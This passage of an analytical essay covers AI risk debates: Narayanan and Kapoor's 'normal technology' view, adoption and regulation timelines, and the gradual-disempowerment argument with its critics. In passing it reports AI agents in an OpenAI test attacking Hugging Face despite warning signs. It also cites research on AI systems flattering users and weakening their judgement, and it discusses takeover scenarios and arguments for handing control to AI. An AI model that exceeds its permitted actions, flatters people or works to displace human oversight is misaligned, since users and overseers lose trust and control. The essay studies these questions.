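Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about competition than Critch does. Companies in many industries, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and aviation, neglected safety when somebody else paid for the accidents, until regulators made the companies pay. Among four developers of self-driving cars, Waymo has been the most cautious and the most successful, while Cruise lost its licence after taking more risks and later closed. That is a small sample, but a carmaker plausibly loses customers after a visible crash.

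"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that social media turned out differently from transport. Researchers still disagree about what harm recommendation algorithms cause, so neither customers nor courts can easily hold a company responsible, and competition from TikTok pushed its rivals to rely on the algorithms even more. The paper predicts that some uses of AI will resemble transport and others will resemble social media. It leaves military AI out of its analysis.

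For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover from it. They want governments to hire technical experts, require reports of AI failures, protect whistleblowers and help defenders use AI to find weaknesses in important software. Most of their recommendations would help whatever AI turns out to be, but some, such as publishing models' weights, would not. Publishing weights prevents a few companies from controlling AI, but they concede that it would make a superintelligent system harder to contain.

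The alternative is nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands. "AI as Normal Technology" objects that the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of training keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly harsh. If everyone depended on the same few models, one flaw could also affect everyone at once, much as computer worms spread widely through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

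### Task length, adoption and law on one scale

Whether institutions can keep pace depends on what they have to keep pace with. The fastest candidate is the length of the tasks that AI can complete, which has recently doubled about every four months, according to estimates that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute published in 2026. If a quantity doubles every *d* months, then over a delay of *T* months it grows by a factor of

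$$2^{T/d},\qquad\text{for example}\qquad 2^{24/4}=2^6=64$$

If a legislature takes two years to act, AI would therefore be able to complete tasks 64 times as long by the end as at the start. This factor depends heavily on the doubling time. It would be about 11 with a doubling time of seven months, METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025, and almost 300 with a doubling time of 89 days, METR's January 2026 estimate for the period since 2024.

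Real laws take about this long. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in August 2024. Most duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). At one doubling every four months, that 16-month postponement alone allows a 16-fold increase. The amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices by a year, to August 2028.

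American states have sometimes been faster. California's law on the most advanced models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, a year after a senator introduced it. New York's legislature passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027.

Businesses adopt AI much more slowly than its abilities grow. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures cited in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%.

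| Measure | Doubling time at the recent pace | Growth over a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks AI can complete | 4 months | 64-fold |
| Large companies expanding their use of agents | 21 months | 2.2-fold |
| American firms using AI | 28 months | 1.8-fold |

The table isn't a forecast, because a percentage can't keep doubling. But if harm grows with the number of firms that use AI, a two-year delay is manageable. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that even these numbers overstate adoption. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In a survey by the American Medical Association, 12% of doctors said they used AI for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

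Counting the firms that use AI can also understate the change, because a firm counts once whether one employee drafts emails with a chatbot or agents write most of its software. A supplier can also change how people use AI without their choosing it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that almost a year after OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose them on a given day. Then GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, and use of reasoning models rose dramatically.

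### How much time unreliability buys

Narayanan and Kapoor expect unreliable AI to hold back adoption. With Stephan Rabanser, they have proposed measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, as the Berkman Klein Center (2026) noted. METR's usual time horizon lets a model fail half the time, which few businesses would accept. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a simple model in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. If *h* is its 50% horizon, the longest task it can complete with probability *p* is then

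$$t_p = h\,\frac{\ln(1/p)}{\ln 2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad t_{0.99}\approx\frac{h}{69}$$

A model with a 12-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 10 minutes. This helps explain how an agent can do impressive work and still be a poor employee. However, those two task lengths differ by a factor of 69, which is only about six doublings. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, agents will be 99% reliable on 12-hour tasks about two years after they can do half of them, and 99.9% reliable after a little more than three years.

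That is enough time to pass a law, but far short of decades. Reliability may improve more slowly than this model implies, because rare failures often have different causes from common ones, as developers of self-driving cars found. If it doesn't, most of the delay Narayanan and Kapoor expect has to come from organisations and laws.

The length of tasks matters to lawmakers mainly when they write a technical threshold into a law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which almost matched GPT-5, falls just below that threshold. The European Commission can still designate such a model individually. Unlike a technical threshold, a law that holds a hospital responsible for harming patients does not need revising when models improve.

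### The Flash Crash of 2010

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Flash Crash as a case in which regulators responded well to a new danger. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. According to the official investigation, the crash began when an investment company sold futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion using a program that adjusted its speed to the volume of trading, regardless of price.

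High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and passed them back and forth. In one 14-second period, they traded over 27,000 contracts but together kept only about 200. The selling program sold faster as this volume rose, because it was built on the assumption that higher volume meant the market could absorb more. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones share index was about 9% below its previous close, and some shares briefly sold for a cent.

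An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers returned and prices began to rise. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Five weeks after the crash, regulators approved a five-minute trading pause for any large company's shares whose price moved 10% within five minutes. They introduced price limits for individual shares as a trial in 2013 and made them permanent in 2019. Prosecutors took until 2015 to charge a trader in London whose fake orders, they alleged, had contributed to the crash.

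Markets recovered this quickly because the failure was obvious to everyone and mostly reversible. The safeguard, a halt in trading, could work even if no one knew what had gone wrong, because it gave people time to notice that the companies were worth as much as before. Exchanges could undo the worst trades because they had a record of every trade.

Slow harm wouldn't trigger a safeguard of this kind. A value that falls 1% a month never comes near a limit of 10% in five minutes, but it loses 45% in five years. Slow harm is also harder to trace to a cause, as social media shows. Nobody could tell from a single missed case that the sepsis tool was missing most of them, so somebody had to compare thousands of alerts with what happened to the patients.

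When harm is irreversible, a pause can only prevent more of it. Nobody can recall stolen data or published model weights the way an exchange can cancel trades. Several of the industries that Narayanan and Kapoor cite became safer only after many people had died. American steamboat boilers had been exploding for more than three decades when Congress set up an effective inspection system in 1852. Learning from disasters worked because enough of society survived each one to pass new laws.

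### Harm that doesn't wait for adoption

Slow adoption protects least against criminals. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs but thinks AI's dangers are less normal, because new abilities can appear that even the developers didn't anticipate. He concludes that governments may have to stop companies from releasing some products.

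In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers can use AI without the slow adoption process that organisations go through. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on how well society prepares. They think defenders often gain more, because defenders can find and fix flaws in their own systems before anyone attacks.

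This reply is incomplete because defenders are mostly organisations, which adopt AI slowly for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give. AI may find a flaw in minutes, but a hospital or a water company still has to test the repair, schedule it and perhaps replace old equipment. An attacker can use the same model the same day. Slow diffusion therefore helps attackers unless defenders get a head start. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that well-run tests before release could provide one.

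They still oppose stronger restrictions. They consider an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it targets harm nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who didn't cause it, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. Controls on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and they estimate that restrictions would delay the spread of a dangerous ability by a few months at most. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about that long.

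The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a problem for another part of the argument, because they were still in a developer's own test and no customer had adopted them. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor imagined a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it stole them, they wrote, its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. But OpenAI's staff saw warning signs from May onwards and let testing continue into July. OpenAI tightened its controls afterwards, but the agents had already done the damage during the test that should have kept unsafe agents from being released. Hugging Face did, however, catch them with the kind of monitoring that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

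AI companies also adopt their own products far faster than anyone else. Anthropic says Claude leads 26% of its AI research, up from less than 1% six months earlier, which would mean the share doubled at least every five or six weeks. The company rated itself, and its staff know the tools unusually well. But it doesn't have to persuade a customer or wait for a regulator, so it avoids most of the barriers that slow adoption in a hospital, and AI companies are where adoption most affects further AI progress.

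Agents may need less reorganisation in ordinary companies too. An agent takes instructions in plain English, works with existing files and could one day plan the reorganisation itself, which an electric motor couldn't do. The software company reached its target within ten months, though in the wider GitHub data the gains shrank at each stage that still needed people. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a lecture at a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan claimed that the deepest changes have barely begun, even among programmers. He suggested that companies might one day have software made for each team instead of buying it, and that such changes take decades.

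### Which predictions have held

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three of their best-known opponents, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. These three had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Both sides agree that AI is a normal technology for now, but that it would stop being one if "strong AGI" arrived within the next decade. By strong AGI they mean systems that do virtually everything at least as well as the best people, only faster and more cheaply.

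The two sides disagree about how such systems could be developed. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would have to learn from long experience in the real world, which laboratories cannot speed up. A reader asked them whether this would still hold if an AI could learn to book complicated travel from 10 examples instead of 10,000. Mistakes and privacy rules would then limit learning much less.

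Some of the shared predictions are coming true early. The five thought AI might match the best people on nearly all existing tests by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 under the standard conditions of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. It scored 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that high test scores don't show that AI can do a job.

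The five also expected that in early 2029 AI still wouldn't be able to discover new science independently, but that prediction looks less secure. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with computer-checked proofs. It warned that the others could contain errors. Research in other fields may still be harder for AI, because mathematics needs no experiments and so is the science where the outside world slows AI down least. Narayanan and Kapoor's August 2026 essay on AI research agents describes two case studies in which agents did the engineering for unpublished studies. The original researchers rejected both results.

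Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted in 2025 that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI raised nearly three times as much real money for charity as professional canvassers. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that donations are a weak test, because people often give willingly. Their objection is fair, but the result still makes their prediction less likely to be right than it seemed.

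Of the forecasts in *AI as Normal Technology*, the economic one has held up best. In May 2026, even Thompson accepted that average growth, unemployment below 5% and rising employment in supposedly threatened jobs were what one would expect from a normal technology. But both sides expected little to happen by now, so after one year it is too early to tell a change that will take decades from one that has barely started. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, an interview with Mounk, Narayanan still expected AI's effects to take decades.

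Narayanan and Kapoor have become more explicit about what would change their minds. In 2025, they wrote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself without people. Narayanan repeated the condition in his July lecture, though he said he wasn't very worried about it. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic doesn't meet the condition, because people still direct the research, but it makes the question of whether AI will learn to improve itself without them more urgent.

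Narayanan and Kapoor's policy also needs governments to act before a disaster, and they have become less hopeful that this will happen. In their reply to Thompson, they blame "sclerosis in the federal government" for the lack of investment in resilience, and they warn that further delay will force policymakers into harsher and less effective controls. One of their own examples of an institution that can't modernise is American air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks are plain to everyone. Whether governments would want to protect people who had lost their economic importance is a separate question.

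## Gradual disempowerment: whether institutions serve people they no longer need

Narayanan and Kapoor fear that governments will act too slowly, but even governments that act quickly might have less reason to act for ordinary people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because none of them could run without people. They expect AI to remove that dependence step by step, and think this could end in catastrophe even if no AI system plans to seize power.

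### Six claims

The argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures shape the future, and at present they give people much of what they want. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems run on human work and thought.
3. As the systems come to need less human work and thought, people lose influence of both kinds.
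4. Some systems already reward results that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble spreads. A company that profits from replacing workers, for instance, can spend the profits on lobbying.
6. If several systems go wrong together, people could permanently lose the power to command resources or affect events, and in the end even the ability to feed themselves.

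Kulveit and colleagues call people's deliberate influence on institutions explicit alignment, and the influence people have because institutions need them implicit alignment. A coffee drinker who boycotts a brand over its treatment of farmers is an example of explicit alignment. Shops stocking coffee because drinkers have money, which most of them earn by working, is implicit alignment, and nobody in the supply chain has to care about the drinkers for it to work. In politics, elections are explicit alignment. A government's need for taxpayers, soldiers and clerks is implicit alignment, because any of them can work badly, leave or refuse an order.

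David Duvenaud, a co-author and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thinks this need explains the rise of democracy. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said that "life can only get so bad when you're needed" and argued that states became stronger, in war and in trade, by schooling their people and sharing power with them.

History suggests that life can be very bad even for people who are needed. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved people and treated them brutally. The Soviet and Chinese governments let millions of peasants starve while taking their grain. Being needed protects people only if they can withhold what others need from them, so implicit alignment has always been weaker for some people than for others.

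### How a state could lose its reason to invest in people

If a country's companies replaced most of their staff with AI, wages would shrink and profits would grow. The American federal government gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from personal income tax and payroll taxes, and only about a tenth from corporate income tax. A government with similar revenue sources would have to start drawing its revenue from AI profits, and the citizens who used to fund it would depend on it for their income.

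People whose work is no longer needed would also lose ways to put pressure on the state. A general strike does little damage when machines do the work, and the state has less reason to keep skilled workers from emigrating if it would otherwise pay them benefits. Soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on crowds, but a government could build automated forces that always obey. A finance minister choosing between retraining people and supplying cheap electricity to data centres would expect much revenue only from the data centres, whose owners can also lobby for them. Policy would therefore favour replacing more workers, which would shrink wages further and give later ministers even less reason to fund retraining.

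A made-up example shows how the incentive changes. Citizens earn 100 in total, and the state taxes their earnings at 30%. Schools cost the state 5 and raise earnings by a quarter, which brings in another 7.5 in tax, so they more than pay for themselves. If AI cuts earnings to 40, the same schools bring in only 3. Let *L* be what citizens earn before the gain from schooling, *t* the tax rate, *b* the proportional gain and *c* the cost of the schools. A state that cared only about revenue would fund them if

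$$t\,b\,L > c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad L > \frac{5}{0.3\times 0.25}\approx 67$$

The profits of AI don't appear in this formula. Even if they made the state ten times richer, and schools easier to afford, it would still have no financial reason to run them. Making the government faster would only speed up the decision not to run them.

Voters can change the decision. Suppose a government expects closing the schools to cost it *v* in lost support, in the same units as the other amounts. It will keep them open if

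$$t\,b\,L + v > c$$

Schools survive with earnings at 100 even if *v* is zero, but with earnings at 40 they survive only if *v* exceeds 2. Elections must then protect schools that the state used to provide out of self-interest. Kulveit and colleagues fear that elections will become weaker just as people rely on them more. Politicians may let AI draft laws that hardly anyone can understand, while AI-generated news and entertainment shape what voters want.

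The obvious remedy is to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would make people depend even more on the state, giving it power over citizens who have already lost most of their power over it. Duvenaud's concern is that if everyone lives on a fixed pool of benefits, each group gains by arguing that others deserve less, whereas people who make their own living can succeed without hurting anyone else. He accepts that people could also campaign together for a larger pool.

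### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Disempowerment is relative if people stay well off but control a shrinking part of what happens, and absolute if they can no longer meet their basic needs. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while people's share of income falls from nearly all of it to 5%. The average person is then about five times richer, though most economic activity serves other purposes. But people could still be priced out of land, like the supervised group in the earlier growth example, and their disempowerment might then become absolute.

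Duvenaud told Wiblin that life would probably look very good for the average person at first, and could stay comfortable for a long time. He expects the danger to come later, when the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or energy becomes scarce. He imagines a family living contentedly on an acre while the government comes to regard them as decadent, because the same acre could support millions of virtual beings. He gives a 70% to 80% chance that much of what people value will be destroyed by 2100. But he also admits that people might keep a small income forever, and that this is one of the fuzzier parts of his story.

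Culture could go through the same two stages, relative and then absolute disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, while their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. Under absolute disempowerment, cultures could come to harm the people in them. In the past, an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it however many people it harmed.

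### Whether the people in charge would let it happen

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the earlier review of agency economics that questioned Hanson's optimism, accepts the point about culture. But in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (August 2025), he argues that the gradual disempowerment paper doesn't explain how everyone could lose power. If AI systems own nothing, all income goes to people who own capital. If AI systems earn wages, competition between copies could leave them almost nothing to save, much as Hanson argued, and governments could tax whatever they did earn.

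Davidson thinks most people could lose their influence to a small group of owners, executives and officials, but that this group would keep control of AI. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and perhaps dozens of people run them. Those people would badly want to keep their power, and they could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose it. He guesses that if researchers solve alignment, total human disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

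In the comments, Kulveit replied that formal power often stops being real power. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much it collects or how the money is spent. Kulveit also asked whom a government's AI would obey. Officials might end up approving whatever it proposed if it served the state as an institution, and the country would be moving toward dictatorship if it served the president personally. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee the first problem and change the AI's goals.

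One reader pointed out that kings lost power through violence or the threat of it. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, a revolution deposed James II, and later monarchs gave up their remaining powers with those examples in mind. That sounds more like an AI takeover than a gradual loss of influence. Duvenaud's other example, the English aristocracy, works better. Landowners had land and political connections and could see the Industrial Revolution happening, yet most of the new wealth went to others. Since those others were still human, the example fits Davidson's forecast at least as well as Duvenaud's.

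The two sides also disagree about whether leaders would get honest advice and follow it. One of Kulveit's co-authors observed that political leaders regularly choose bad advisers today. Another suggested that a leader might understand the warning and still accept a bargain that keeps him rich and powerful for a hundred years before his AI takes over. Even if all the leaders wanted to stop, they could fail to agree on how to divide the benefits of stopping.

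Davidson himself suggested how honest advice might disappear. Customers might prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant dangers, so companies would sell those and gradually convince themselves that nothing was wrong. Research by Anthropic gives this some support. The company looked for conversations in which an AI system might weaken a person's own judgement, and found that users tended to rate them favourably at the time but poorly when they appeared to have acted on what the system told them. The rate of these conversations was rising. But a head of state can probably get better advice than an ordinary customer, and Davidson doubts that market pressure would be strong enough to suppress every warning.

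He is persuasive about the few people at the top, who have the motive and the means to protect themselves. Everyone else has less reason to feel reassured, since someone with no shares or public office loses influence in both his forecast and Kulveit's.

### Rights without work

People may be able to keep their rights without being useful, as retired people already do. They produce little for the market, yet pensions are among the largest items in many national budgets. Retired people vote in large numbers, and most workers expect to be old one day and don't want to support their parents alone. Pensions show that a state can look after millions of people it doesn't need, but they exist in societies where most voters still work or used to.

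Ownership could protect people in a similar way. Davidson suggested that governments give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on a new political decision every year. Kulveit objected that the state would still have to enforce their property rights. Davidson replied that the state already does this, and asked what would change.

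A co-author gave a good answer, which is that wages are a form of insurance against losing property. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. People would lose that insurance exactly when property became their only source of income.

The same co-author noted in 2025 that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Legal access does little for people who have no money to invest, and early investors may already have made most of the gain. A reader pointed out that such restrictions would keep out AI systems at least as much as people. The restrictions would concentrate wealth among people with access, as Davidson expects.

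Davidson also thought that people with most of the money would keep control of culture, because they would decide what to pay for. Kulveit disagreed because culture largely determines what people want. He claimed that people running anonymous political accounts from India and Pakistan have influenced Elon Musk, who is over ten million times richer than they are. Another reader was more hopeful, arguing that if AI can produce unlimited entertaining material, groups that defend human interests might need only 1% of the money spent on such material to make something as engaging as the other side's.

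### States that live on oil and diamonds

Kulveit and colleagues support their argument about taxes with the example of rentier states, whose governments rely mainly on outside income such as oil revenue. They discuss these states only briefly, but few other countries provide as close a test of the argument. The institutions that existed before the money arrived seem to make a large difference.

| Country | Before the boom | Afterwards |
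|---|---|---|
| Norway | A long-established democracy when companies found oil in 1969 | Remained democratic and saves much of its oil revenue in a public fund |
| Botswana | An elected government when geologists found large diamond deposits in 1967 | Kept holding elections, and voters replaced the ruling party in 2024; inequality remains high |
| Kuwait | A monarchy when oil exports began in 1946 | Generous public services; an elected parliament since 1963, which the emir suspended in 2024 |
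| Equatorial Guinea | A dictatorship when oil production took off in the 1990s | The same president still rules, and much of the population remains poor |

Four countries are too few to generalize from, and researchers who have compared many more disagree. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked individual countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil and minerals generally hadn't made them less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm began in the 1970s, when governments took over oil income that had gone to foreign companies. Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik found in 2006 that plentiful resources slowed economic growth only where institutions were weak.

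Norway is the most encouraging case, but its government has always depended on its citizens. Most adults work and pay tax, and the country's oil fund pays for only part of the budget. Norway shows that a democracy can handle a large outside income, but it doesn't show whether one would survive if its citizens had nothing to contribute.

The small, rich Gulf states come closer, because foreigners do most of the work in private companies. Their citizens live comfortably but have little political power, which resembles relative disempowerment without the absolute kind. The foreign workers have far fewer rights, even though these economies depend on their labour, so here too being needed isn't enough to secure rights. They can't vote, and many can't easily change employers.

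Rulers who don't need their people's taxes may still fear a revolt. When protests spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion in new benefits, housing and jobs. But a king who fears revolt also needs loyal police and soldiers, and AI could provide those. The oil states suggest that a government that doesn't depend on its people tends to give them less of a voice but doesn't necessarily neglect them. They don't show how such a government would act if it also had nothing to fear from its people.

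### Whether people would fight back

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that people in such scenarios are too passive. He says Kulveit and his co-authors describe only feedback that makes the problem worse. He expects people to react against AI too, perhaps by joining unions, voting for restrictions or sabotaging machines, as the Luddites did in English textile towns in 1811 and 1812.

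He also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies, so both might restrain AI in ways the United States would not. Jedlička introduces the term "social singularity" for the moment when people's reactions to the AI they expect become strong enough to change how it develops. Forecasting disempowerment could then help prevent it.

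This is a fair criticism of the original paper, which says little about conflict beyond warning that AI could help a state predict and suppress unrest. But Duvenaud had already discussed conflict more in his interview with Wiblin. He imagines a country where 30% or 40% of people have lost their jobs and have time to protest every day. Governments tolerate blocked roads today partly because most people have to go back to work. In his view, a state facing permanent protest would collapse unless it restricted people's freedom, and it would no longer need them to move around freely and do their jobs.

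Whether resistance works depends partly on when it happens. Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI, because the studios still needed scripts. The Luddites could hurt factory owners only by breaking machines, and the government sent thousands of troops against them and made machine-breaking a capital crime. If AI makes workers less necessary, they have more to gain from organising early. Jedlička accepts that suppressed unrest can strengthen the existing order, and he thinks gradual disempowerment could continue for years before a sudden revolt interrupts it.

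### Ways to measure lost influence

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), both at RAND, try to make the idea precise in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. Their model concerns decisive coalitions, groups that can settle a question if their members agree. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes three ways people could lose control of decisions. An organisation can automate a decision so that nobody votes on it, or in effect add AI systems to the group that decides. AI can also choose the options people see.

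Suppose a committee of nine people decides by simple majority and starts adding AI members. With eight AI members, the nine people can still win any vote if they stick together. With nine, neither side can win alone, and with ten, the AI members can win without any human votes. Neither of the last two additions looks dramatic, but together they shift control from the people to the AI members. If an AI system instead picks three proposals out of 200 for the committee to consider, all nine people keep their votes but can no longer choose any of the other 197. The same could happen with the menus of options in Drexler's scheme.

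Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations track how many people belong to the groups that settle decisions, and check whether they could return those decisions to people if necessary, which would require keeping staff who know how to do the work. Boudreaux also suggests measuring how often people overrule AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide. A fall in how often people overrule a system is hard to interpret, because the system may have improved or people may have stopped checking it. Data are needed to estimate how often people lose control in the way a model of this kind suggests they might.

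Labour's share of income is the best-known economic measure. Kulveit and colleagues cite data that put it at around 60% of American GDP for more than a century. A narrower official series, covering non-farm businesses, fell from above 60% around 2000 to about 54% in 2025. Most of the fall came before companies began to use large language models, so AI can't be the main cause.

The labour share would also be an imperfect warning sign. It could fall while workers became richer through shares in their pension funds, or stay high while well-paid managers approved decisions they no longer understood. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's own share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much money it spends without supervision. They would also measure how much popular culture people still produce, and use the complexity of new laws as a rough sign of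 whether citizens can understand them. Most of these measures are still only proposals. With better measurements, we could tell whether people are losing influence, but not whether that is bad.

### Whether losing influence would be bad

Kulveit and colleagues would consider it an enormous loss if people lost most of their influence, even peacefully and while remaining comfortable, because humanity could no longer direct the world's resources towards its own goals. One commenter on the paper disagreed, citing the British aristocracy, which lost much of its power as industry grew. Few people now regret that change. Individual aristocrats could still live well, and most other people lived better. The commenter argued that if AI systems turn out to have interests that count morally, a world in which they hold most of the power could be good, as long as the law protects people's lives and property.

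One commenter pointed out that every individual is already helpless against the rest of society and relies on the law for protection. Another asked whether chimpanzees could ever have set up laws to keep people out of their forests. Legal protection works largely because almost everyone is equally vulnerable and wants the same laws, but AI systems that held most of the power might not need that protection.

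Davidson defends handing over control for a different reason. He writes that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and AI that really shared their aims could govern better than they do. Keeping people in charge might then be a serious mistake, and he compares it to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

When Wiblin asked about the moral philosophy behind his view, Duvenaud said he thought people's own values determine what is good, so people should stay in a position to decide. If they conclude that AI systems deserve the future, they can hand it over. He would find it very strange if uncontrolled competition pushed people aside and then produced a world they would have wanted. Wiblin replied that a future without human control could still be good, because some things may be good whatever people think of them, and the wishes of conscious machines might count too.

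The best argument for Duvenaud's position is that people who keep control can give it up later, but may never get it back once they lose it. But waiting does harm if people govern badly in the meantime. And if Davidson is right about who will own the AI systems, the people in control could be a few dozen owners and officials. Everyone else might then have good reason to prefer an AI that served them all.
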